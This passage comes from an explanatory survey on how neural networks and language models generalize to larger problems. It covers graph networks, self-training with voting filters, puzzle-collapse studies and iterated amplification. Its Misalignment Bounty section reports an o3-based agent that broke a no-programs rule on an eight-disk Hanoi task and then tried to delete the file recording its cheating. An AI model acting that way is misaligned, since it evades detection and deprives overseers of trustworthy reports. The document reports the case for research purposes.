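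If the network sums messages over an unlimited number of neighbours, no finite training set is enough. In a graph where all n nodes are joined to each other, every node has degree n − 1, and no finite list of training degrees comes close to all the values that n − 1 can take. Edge counting depends on such sums, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, although this doesn't prove that edge counting is impossible to learn.

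In general, the theorem shows that a suitable training set exists without giving a practical way to build it. For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues do build one, and it contains only K + 1 paths. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for ε below 1/2, every K-step distance d is correct to within ε(d + 1). With ε = 0.01, a distance of 50 is off by at most 0.51. The guarantee has several conditions:

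- The input marks the source node.
- The network combines messages by their minimum and has exactly K rounds.
- The loss includes a specific penalty on the sizes of the weights. Both the strength of this penalty and the edge weights in the training paths grow exponentially with K.
- Training reaches a low enough loss, which the team observed but didn't prove.

The team trained networks for two or three steps and tested them on random graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes. On the most varied test set, the average error score was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. Without a marked source, the error was above 0.8 at both sizes. With a standard penalty on squared weights, the error averaged 0.034 at 64 nodes, and the three seeds gave very different results.

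The graphs in these tests grew, but the number of steps stayed the same. In the four-node example, a perfect two-step network gives C a distance of 6, which is correct under the theorem even though the true distance is 4. Longer routes need more steps, which require either a new network or repeated use of the same one, and errors can build up with repeated use. The guarantee also depends on knowing the algorithm in advance. The researchers chose the minimum, the number of rounds and the training paths because they knew the target was Bellman-Ford.

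### What tests on larger graphs have found

In 2022, Petar Veličković and colleagues released CLRS, a benchmark of 30 algorithms that became a standard test of whether networks can handle larger instances. It supplies each algorithm's intermediate states along with the inputs and final answers. *GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that GNNs can do well on such tasks when they receive such intermediate states as hints. It introduces a benchmark that includes 21 datasets for seven graph algorithms, all with larger graphs in the test set than in training. GNNs and graph transformers performed well overall but didn't fully extrapolate to larger graphs or to new kinds of graph.

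Graphs can change in more than size between training and use. *GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) generates families of graphs with adjustable properties, such as how often linked nodes belong to the same community. It finds that a model's success on the graph it was trained on is a poor guide to its success on new graphs. How well models performed after a change depended on both their design and the type of graph they were trained on.

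Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, separate the number of nodes from the number of steps. They trained networks on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of 1,000 to 20,000. In each task, values spread from node to node for a set number of steps, which was five at 200 nodes. In one task the number stayed at five for every graph size. In the others it grew with the graph, reaching 50 in the most demanding task.

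The networks could repeat the same round as often as needed, but whether this helped depended on the training labels. When the labels gave the correct partial result after each round, the best number of rounds grew with the size of the task. When they gave only the final answer, the best number stayed at the number used in training, and further rounds increased the error. The networks trained only on final answers had learned to produce the answer after a fixed number of rounds and hadn't learned the step that each round should perform.

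Even with labels for every step, the best number of rounds on the most demanding task stopped growing at about 2.5 times the training depth, because each round added a small error and helped less than the one before. Wang and colleagues also needed labelled graphs of each test size to choose the number of rounds, and they leave choosing it without labels to future work.

A more practical test used chip placement, where a network predicts the position of each component. The networks trained first on designs of up to 500 components, then on designs of 500 to 1,000, and were tested on designs of up to 2,800. On the largest designs, a network with repeated rounds had an average error of 5.30, compared with 7.54 for one with a fixed number of rounds. The better network's error was only 1.11 on designs of 400 to 600 components, but some of the increase on the largest designs may reflect the larger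 area of those chips.

Large graphs pose an additional problem for language models, which usually receive them as text. In the tests in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro, 2026), a list of the edges in a 2,000-node graph takes about 58,000 tokens. The paper's system, GREG, gives the language model only the list of nodes as text, which takes about 11,000 tokens. A GNN and a graph transformer encode the connections as vectors, which GREG adds inside the language model's layers.

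The largest training graph had 440 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 2,000, with 50 questions per task at each size. On shortest paths, GREG declined only slightly beyond the training range, while models that read the edges as text declined sharply. On tasks where the work grows with the length of the answer, every model got steadily worse. GREG gave the exact number of edges less often than a text-based model, although its estimates were closer on average. Exact counting was also the weak point in the theory of Yehudai and colleagues, but GREG is a very different kind of network, so the cause may be different.

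### Valid solutions and best solutions

Computers can find shortest paths quickly without a neural network. For many other graph problems, exact methods can take too long to be practical on large graphs, and researchers hope that a neural network trained on small graphs will find good solutions faster. Whether anyone can check its answers depends on what it is supposed to find.

One such problem is graph colouring, which means giving each node a colour so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. A program can check a colouring by looking at each edge once, so even a graph with a million edges is easy to check. Checking that no colouring uses fewer colours is much harder. Three nodes all joined to each other prove that a graph needs at least three colours. A ring of 31 nodes also needs three, but it contains no such triangle, so the proof has to use the fact that 31 is odd. No known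 method finds the minimum number of colours quickly for every graph, and even getting close to the minimum is as hard as a large class of problems that nobody can solve quickly.

The same asymmetry appears in the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Anyone can check a proposed assignment by substituting it into the formula. To show that no assignment works, a solver has to supply a proof, and with known methods the proof can be exponentially long.

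NeuroSAT, a message-passing network that Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced in 2018, learned from labels that said only whether each formula was satisfiable. Running it for more rounds let it solve larger formulas than any in training. The researchers extracted values for a formula's variables from the network's vectors and checked them directly, so they didn't have to trust the network when it found a solution, but it gave no proof when it classified a formula as unsatisfiable.

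The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city. A program can easily check that a tour visits each city and add up its length, but this doesn't show whether a shorter tour exists. Researchers usually report the optimality gap, the percentage by which a tour is longer than the shortest one. To calculate it, they must first find the shortest tour with a conventional solver. Yehudai and colleagues list a 2020 study of this problem by Chaitanya Joshi and colleagues among those that found it difficult to generalize to larger sizes.

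*Contrastive Neural Algorithmic Reasoning for Graph Coloring* (Le, Zhao and Weber, 2026) trained GNNs on rings of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on rings of 7,000 to 7,019. It counted a colouring as a success if fewer than 5% of the edges joined nodes of the same colour, so a successful colouring could still contain errors. By this standard, the best model succeeded on every large ring, in under 0.1 seconds each. Two earlier methods, which start afresh on every graph, ran out of time after 15 minutes.

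The colourings were less impressive. On the ring of 7,000 nodes, the model used 3.5 colours on average and left 1.3% of the edges in conflict, or about 93 edges. Alternating two colours would have produced no conflicts. The 5% allowance for conflicts can also make a result look better than the best valid colouring. A graph of ten nodes all joined to each other needs ten colours for a valid colouring, but the model passed with about eight. Where Le and colleagues didn't know the minimum number of colours, they compared the model with a simple greedy method. A low ratio could then mean that the model was good, that the greedy method was poor or that the model had used its allowance for conflicts.

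GraphBench has a different way to score networks when the optimum is unknown. One of its problems is to find the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. In one version, the network predicts the size of this set, and the benchmark compares the prediction with a solver's answer. Stoll and colleagues note that solvers can take too long on large graphs. In the other version, a program turns the network's output into a valid set, and the score is the size of that set. This score can be used to rank two networks on graphs of any size, but without the optimum nobody can tell how far the better one falls short of it.

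## Training on a model's own answers at growing sizes

Most of the networks described so far were trained on small problems and then tested on large ones without further training. Another approach is to keep training as the problems grow, which requires labels for the larger problems. A trainer who has correct labels at every size only has to decide when to introduce the larger problems. If correct labels are available only for small problems, the model can label the rest.

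### Schedules and a few long examples

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, compared ways of ordering correctly labelled problems. They trained recurrent networks to read short computer programs one character at a time and predict their output, and to add two numbers of equal length. A simple curriculum, which began with one-digit numbers and added a digit whenever progress stopped, sometimes did worse than training on full-size problems from the start. A better schedule mixed this gradual growth with problems of random size, so the network always saw some hard ones.

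With that schedule, the network predicted 99% of individual symbols correctly on nine-digit sums, but it received the correct earlier digits of the answer before predicting each new one. The training data included nine-digit sums, so the result shows that a curriculum can make a task easier to learn, but it doesn't test extrapolation.

Adding a few large examples to the training set can also help a model solve large problems. Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023). The models got no six-digit by three-digit products right. When the team replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with products of 35-digit numbers, accuracy at 35 digits rose to nearly 100%. This method, which they call priming, didn't work with fewer than 25 long examples.

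However, priming with 35-digit numbers didn't help at the lengths in between. A model primed only on even lengths learned only even lengths. Priming on every length from 6 to 35 took 500 examples and gave over 95% accuracy at each. An overseer who can get a few correct labels on large problems may therefore benefit a lot, but in these experiments the labels helped only at the sizes they covered.

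### One size at a time

Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, use no correct labels on large problems at all. For addition with reversed digits, their procedure works as follows:

1. Train a transformer on 2 million correctly labelled sums of up to 16 digits.
2. Generate 50,000 new problems with 17 digits and record the model's answers.
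3. For harder tasks, discard answers that look wrong, without consulting the correct ones.
4. Continue training on the original data and all the self-labelled data, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.
5. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The method depends on the model being mostly right one step beyond its training range. The networks were small (14 million weights) and had no positional encoding.

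| Task | Correct labels up to | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | near perfect to 100 digits | not needed |
| Copying strings | 10 symbols | perfect to over 120 symbols | not needed |
| Addition in normal order | 10 digits | collapses within 10 rounds | over 98% to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% at 6 × 6 digits | near perfect at 9 × 9, perfect at 10 × 10 with a faster schedule |
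| Mazes | routes of 9 hops | collapses | routes of 30 hops |

The reversed-addition models also handled long carries, on which the Neural GPU had failed. Lee and colleagues took models that had started with 10-digit sums and then trained on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits, and tested them on sums chosen for their carries. Accuracy stayed near perfect with reversed digits even when a carry ran through 20 columns, but fell to 80% with digits in normal order.

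For multiplication, the models wrote out partial products and running totals. Going straight from 5-by-5-digit problems to 6-by-6-digit ones worked poorly, so the team lengthened one number at a time, starting with sizes such as 6-by-1 and 1-by-6 digits.

The mazes were trees of 30 nodes, so only one route joins any two nodes without backtracking. A route of nearly 30 hops passes through almost all of them, so the longest routes need more steps but offer fewer wrong turns at each step. In a separate test, the team kept the routes at nine hops and added nodes. Accuracy declined gradually without filtering, while filtering kept the model's own labels over 99.7% correct.

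Success also depends on the starting point and the size of the steps. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a very similar network on sums of 3 to 7 digits in normal order, then added two digits per round. Training the network on its own direct answers to the longer sums improved it little or not at all. Building each label from answers to smaller sums worked better.

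Lee and colleagues found that models extrapolated further after each round, so later steps could be larger. In their faster schedule for addition and copying, each round included every size at which the model scored over 99% on a test set. For multiplication, a faster schedule cut the rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 digits from 41 to 19. The team acknowledges that trainers wouldn't normally have test accuracy at larger sizes and would need a substitute. *Teaching by Failure* (2025) builds its curriculum from the model's mistakes and similarly needs a verifier to find them.

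### Filtering by length and by vote

Lee and colleagues filter answers in two ways, neither of which uses the correct answer. One is length filtering, which works because most wrong answers to larger problems are too short, the model having dropped digits or skipped steps. The filter removes answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. For multiplication, the limit was a gap of 10 symbols. Whoever sets the filter still has to know that problems of the same size should have answers of about the same length.

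Majority voting compares answers from models trained with different random seeds. For multiplication, the team trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four of them gave it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

The vote reaches 93.3% accuracy by discarding many of the problems. If the five models' average accuracy is 31%, an average of 1.55 models are right on each problem, so four or more can be right on at most 1.55 / 4, or 39%, of the problems. Since 93.3% of the answers that pass are right, those answers can cover at most about 42% of the problems. The rest get no label, and they may well be the harder ones.

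Voting works better if the models stay different. When all five trained on the same self-generated data, they extrapolated less well than when each trained on its own data. Giving a single model five times as much unfiltered data was worse than giving it the usual amount.

On mazes, the team compared voting against a partial external checker, which could test whether each move followed an edge and whether the route ended at the goal. Checking the moves helped much more than checking only the end. A unanimous vote among three models did about as well as the checker. But a vote can only detect disagreement, so it misses an illegal move that all three models make. The checker can reject such a move because it tests each move against the maze.

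### How errors build up

Without a good enough filter, wrong labels at one size make the model less accurate at the next, where it produces more wrong labels. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. A bound from Shin and colleagues helps explain it. Suppose a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, and the trained model disagrees with such labels on a fraction L of new problems of the same kind. The model's error rate is then between ρ − L and ρ + L. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with the labels on 2% of problems, its error rate is between 8% and 12%. To be much more accurate than its labels, a model has to disagree with many of the wrong ones.

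How much harm wrong labels do depends on the kind of error. Lee and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the labels on 19-digit sums with random numbers of the same length, and the model still performed well. A random number has no connection with the sum, so the model can't learn a rule that predicts it. The models' own mistakes had patterns. Wrong digits were usually off by one, and missing digits were mostly near the end of the answer. Artificial errors of these kinds did more harm than random numbers. The models' own labels also did more harm than partly random labels of similar accuracy. Models that had been through 20 rounds tolerated more errors than those that had been through five.

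The models also came to repeat their own mistakes. The team collected the 19-digit sums that a model had labelled wrongly and retested the model on them after further rounds of training. Its accuracy on these sums fell, so training had reinforced the errors. This didn't always cause a collapse, because a model could memorize some wrong answers as exceptions and still extrapolate. More data didn't reliably help. Models that scored below 98% at 11 digits got worse when they trained on more of their own 11-digit answers.

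### A theorem about doubling

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that self-training can extend a model's range in an idealized setting. (A different Huang led the work on C-RASP.) Each problem gives a starting value and a list of actions, and the model writes the value after each action. The result differs for two kinds of action.

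One kind works like moving the hand of a clock. On a six-hour clock numbered 0 to 5, starting at 4 and moving forward by 3, then 5, then 1 gives 1, then 0, then 1. Exactly one action leads from any given value to any other. The other kind works like rearranging cups with a ball under one of them. With five cups there are 120 rearrangements, and 24 of them move the ball from the second position to the fourth.

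At each step, attention has to find the current value and the next action in the list. In the clock task, using the wrong action usually gives a wrong answer, so training focuses attention sharply on the right one. In the cup task, a wrong rearrangement often happens to move the ball to the right cup, so training can reach a low loss while attention is still partly on the wrong actions. This does little harm on short lists, but longer lists contain more wrong actions that attention can land on.

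The guarantees reflect this difference. After training on chains of one and two actions, the clock network solves chains of length up to about d^c, where d is the number of symbols in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. For the cup task, the theorem guarantees only a doubling of length. Self-training repeats this doubling. The model labels chains twice as long as those it was trained on, trains on them, and can then solve chains twice as long again. Going from 2 actions to 1,024 takes nine doublings.

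A clock network trained on chains of five actions was almost perfect on chains of 160 without self-training. A cup network reached the same level after training on its own labels for chains of 10, 20 and 40 actions.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The transformer has one layer and no positional encoding, and the vocabulary is very large.
- The network learns single actions from correct labels, and that part of it then stays fixed.
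- Only two of the 25 blocks in the attention matrix can change during training.
- The model's labels at each stage are the same as the correct ones.

The proof derives the last condition from the high accuracy of the previous stage, so the trainer doesn't have to ensure it separately. But the condition limits the theorem to cases where there are no errors to build up. Lee and colleagues' multiplication models failed on most problems one digit beyond their training range, so they needed a filter that the theorem doesn't describe.

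### What agreement can certify

A vote among models removes errors they make independently, but not errors they share. Suppose five models answer the same 1,000 problems, each with 80% accuracy, and an answer passes if at least four models give it.

If the errors are independent, at least four models are right on

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737

of the problems, or about 737. At least four are wrong on only 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0067 of them, or about seven. Even if wrong models always gave the same wrong answer, over 99% of the answers that pass would be correct.

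Suppose all five models have learned the same faulty rule, and it gives the wrong answer on the same 200 of the 1,000 problems. All 1,000 answers pass unanimously, but 20% are wrong. The models would also agree if they had all learned to ignore every digit beyond the twentieth column.

Real cases are likely to mix shared and independent errors. If the models share a fault on 50 problems and each makes another 150 errors independently, about 830 answers pass and no more than about 53 are wrong. The vote reduces the error rate from 20% to about 6%, but nearly all the remaining errors come from the shared fault, and models learn consistent errors like these most easily.

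The multiplication results seem to fit this pattern. About 7% of the answers that passed the vote were wrong, even though at least four models had given the same answer. Unrelated mistakes would hardly ever produce the same 11-digit product, so most of these errors were probably shared. Most wrong answers in the voting experiment were too short, which explains why adding the length filter improved the results further. The filter uses a fact about multiplication that doesn't come from the models.

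Earlier experiments had both kinds of error. Averaging several Neural GPUs could remove their single-digit mistakes but not their failures on long carries. If several models shared the faulty hundreds-digit rule from Shintani's experiments, a vote among them would select the wrong answers it produces.

Language models can also train on votes without separate copies. In a common method, a single model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most frequent one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why this often works even when many votes are wrong. Each training step combines the adjustments from many questions. If the errors on B questions are unrelated, their combined effect grows only as √B, while the effect of correct labels grows in proportion to B. With 256 questions, the effect of the errors grows by a factor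 of 16 and the effect of correct labels by a factor of 256. The effect of errors that push in the same direction also grows in proportion to B, so using more questions per step doesn't remove them.

To test this, they took correct marks for a model's answers and reversed up to 30% of them at random. The direction of the training step stayed the same. Reversing the same share by a common rule, starting with the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, did not preserve the direction. In the five models they examined, errors from voting on mathematics questions were about as unrelated as random ones. Training on correct answers still produced a better model in the end.

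*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions on which a model's majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on its own majority answers to competition mathematics problems, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. The model became almost completely consistent while its accuracy fell to zero.

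*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This is one of the models in which Wilson and colleagues had found unrelated errors, but they had measured it only before training. As voting continued, the model came to answer "1" to almost every question, and its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. A trainer without the correct answers would have seen only the average training reward, which rose from 1.354 to 1.996.

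## Puzzles of growing size given to language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task from scratch. A large language model has trained on a vast amount of text before it is given a puzzle, and outsiders rarely know which similar puzzles were in its training data. Researchers can therefore learn little from puzzle tests about what correct labels on small cases taught the model, but they can learn whether success on small cases is a good sign of success on large ones.

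### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg. Solving the puzzle with n disks therefore means moving n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest, and moving the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

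M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves. The rule is equally short for any number of disks, but each extra disk doubles the work.

### Where the models broke down

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested language models on Hanoi and three other puzzles:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
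- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main tests used reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

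Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles were large enough. On Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. With 12 disks, it sometimes came before move 50. On River Crossing, most models failed even with three pairs, which need 11 crossings, and the first mistake came at about the fourth crossing.

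Giving the models an algorithm didn't help on Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The Hanoi algorithm was the recursive method described above, but the one for Checker Jumping was a general trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution for only about 12 disks. Some models also cut their answers short on purpose, explaining that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. However, Lawsen ran few trials, and Hanoi is a standard programming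 exercise whose solution a model could reproduce from memory.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in the latest version of their paper, removing the Hanoi tests with more than 12 disks but pointing out that the collapse began at sizes that fit easily within the limit. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. That could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move 40 steps into the solution.

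The most serious objection concerned River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included such cases and counted every answer as a failure, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero. The latest version of the paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main finding stands because most models failed from three pairs onwards.

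Every puzzle the evaluators set with up to five pairs had a solution, and they wrongly assumed that larger ones would too. Their program could judge any crossing correctly at any size, but it didn't check whether a solution existed. A computer could have checked this by searching all 2¹³ = 8,192 ways that twelve people and a boat can be on the two banks. An overseer of harder work may not be able to run such a search. If a trainer used scores like these as rewards, an honest "impossible" would receive no more reward than an invented solution.

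### Three causes of failure

A model can fail on a large puzzle for different reasons, which leave different traces:

- It may not know the rule or be unable to find a solution. It then tends to fail early, even when the solution is short.
- It may know the rule but slip while carrying it out. The risk of at least one slip grows with the number of moves.
- It may run out of room, or stop because it expects to. The moves it has written may all be correct, but the list is incomplete.

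The River Crossing failures with three pairs look like the first kind, while most Hanoi failures at eight to ten disks look like slips. *LEAD* (2026) further divides slips into choosing the wrong move and recording a move's result wrongly. To tell these apart, it gives models the best strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has them write the puzzle's state after every move.

Even rare errors accumulate over a long solution, as they do over the digits of a long sum. If errors are independent, a model that gets each move right with probability p gets all T moves right with probability pᵀ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model has a 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%, chance of completing all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

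| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy can collapse within a few sizes even though the model is as reliable on each move as before. The effect also works in the other direction. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about

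H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per move has a 50% chance of making 69 moves without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the number rises to 693 moves, and at 99.99% to 6,931. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would be hard to detect in a test of single moves, but it lets the model make ten times as many moves with the same chance of success.

### When the error rate itself changes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Each model was given a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, it received a word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

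Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free by turn 15 when it answered without written reasoning. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

One cause was the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with versions that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more it made at turn 100. Larger models performed better in long conversations but were no less affected by their earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

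The team also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors at a constant rate don't fit the data well. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text until they push the model to a wrong token. In their model, accuracy on a task of length c is the probability that

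E₁² + E₂² + … + E_q² < τ²

where q is the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, τ is a fixed threshold, and each E is a random error whose typical size grows in proportion to c. Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls away.

They tested this on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of Hanoi, the prompt gave a simple formula for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed, and the curve fitted their model. They conclude that the collapse comes from small errors accumulating rather than from a failure of reasoning. The good fit is only indirect evidence about what happens inside the networks, but it shows that a sudden collapse needn't mean that a language model has lost the rule.

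### Long arithmetic in late 2026

Newer models can carry out much longer calculations. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026 with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits by 20 digits. The models could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, including their reasoning. The table shows how many of 20 problems some of the models answered exactly.

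| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If errors are independent, getting 19 of 20 thousand-digit sums right corresponds to about 99.995% accuracy per column. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens on 17 of the 18 longest sums it missed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out, and their wrong answers looked just like their correct ones, so someone without a calculator could not have told them apart.

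Models do far worse when they can't write out their reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that under this restriction most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but that even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones.

Mistakes in direct answers can also be hard to spot. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a rough estimate would often fail to expose the mistake. When the tens digit was wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker version of this pattern, while the Llama and Gemma models didn't show it.

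Mohsenvand also built a system that is exact at every length. A small language model reads three cells of a worksheet at a time and writes the next digit and carry, while an ordinary program lays out the worksheet and moves the three-cell view. Only 2,446 views can occur, and the model passed a test on all of them. As with the recursive addition program of Cai and colleagues, this finite check covers inputs of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct.

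The guarantee holds only if the model has no access to its earlier steps. Mohsenvand proves that if it does have access, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests is enough. For any such set, the proof constructs a model that passes every test but fails on a longer calculation, because a small influence from earlier steps grows as the calculation gets longer. Real models may not have this fault, but passing tests can't rule it out.

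### When size changes what a model does

The formula for compounding errors assumes that a model works the same way on puzzles of every size and only takes more steps on larger ones. In several of these experiments, the models worked differently as the puzzles grew. In the Apple study, the models wrote longer chains of thought for larger puzzles, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were usually well below their output limits. This drop was clearest in o3-mini.

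Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose results on ordinary addition didn't fit Raju and Netrapalli's formula at all. When the researchers told it to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its results fitted. They suspect it had been using different procedures for numbers of different lengths.

A model can also respond to a large puzzle by breaking the rules. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine winners among 295 entries. The top prize went to an entry that used a Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

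The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, had to work out the moves itself, without writing a program. It could enter up to 25 moves in each of 20 steps, which was enough for the 255-move solution. On its second step, the agent wrote a short program that generated the whole solution and then tried to enter all the moves at once. The game detected the cheating, created a file that marked the attempt as invalid, and warned that it would report the agent's actions. The agent then tried to delete the file.

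In Lawsen's test, writing such a program was the correct answer and a sign that the model understood the puzzle, but here the instructions prohibited it. A three-disk puzzle needs only seven moves, so a program would save little effort, and an overseer who had watched only small puzzles might never have seen the agent break this rule.

The case doesn't prove that size caused the cheating, because Turtayev and colleagues didn't try other sizes or wordings, entrants could refine their prompts until an agent misbehaved, and this prompt included an instruction to avoid overthinking. But it shows that checking the final position isn't enough, because a scripted solution and one worked out by hand both end with eight disks on the last peg. The game could distinguish them only by searching the agent's command history.

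## Building answers to large problems from answers to small ones

The models that trained on their own answers mostly labelled each larger problem directly, so a systematic error could pass from one size to the next. A trainer can instead build each label from answers to smaller problems. To label a 21-digit sum, for example, a program can ask the model to add the last 20 digits of each number, then add the remaining column and the carry without the model. A model that ignores everything beyond the twentieth column from the right would receive a label that contradicts its rule.

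Extrapolation works only if the model has learned a rule that holds at sizes nobody has labelled. Building labels for a larger problem from answers to smaller ones works if those answers are right and whoever splits the problem also combines them correctly. The model still has to learn from the new labels, but it no longer has to infer the intended behaviour at the larger size from smaller examples.

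### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building answers to large problems from answers to small ones as a way to train models on questions too large for a person to answer or judge. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes for a task and can delegate parts of it to 100 very fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, the group can do far more than one person, though it may still be unable to do some tasks.

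Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate such a group without ever assembling all of it. It uses an overseer H, a model X that learns to answer questions, and a second model H′ that learns to imitate the overseer. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks a smaller one that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H writes an answer to the original question.
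2. H′ trains on records of these sessions, learning which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ takes over H's role and works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X trains to give those answers directly, without asking subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so only the questions that H can answer alone get useful labels. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns the new answers. H never has to see all the material. For a question about a hundred-page design document, H can ask X about smaller and smaller parts until each question concerns a single fact.

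### Halving a power

One of the test tasks was to apply a permutation many times. A permutation σ sends each element of a list to another, and σᵏ(x) is where x ends up after k applications. The overseer splits the question by halving k:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 3 and 3 back to 1. To find σ¹³(1), the overseer needs two sixth powers and one more application:

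- X answers that σ⁶(1) is 4 and that σ⁶(4) is 2. The overseer looks up σ(2), which is 5, so σ¹³(1) = 5.
- X learned σ⁶(1) from an earlier label, made from σ³(1) = 5 and σ³(5) = 4.
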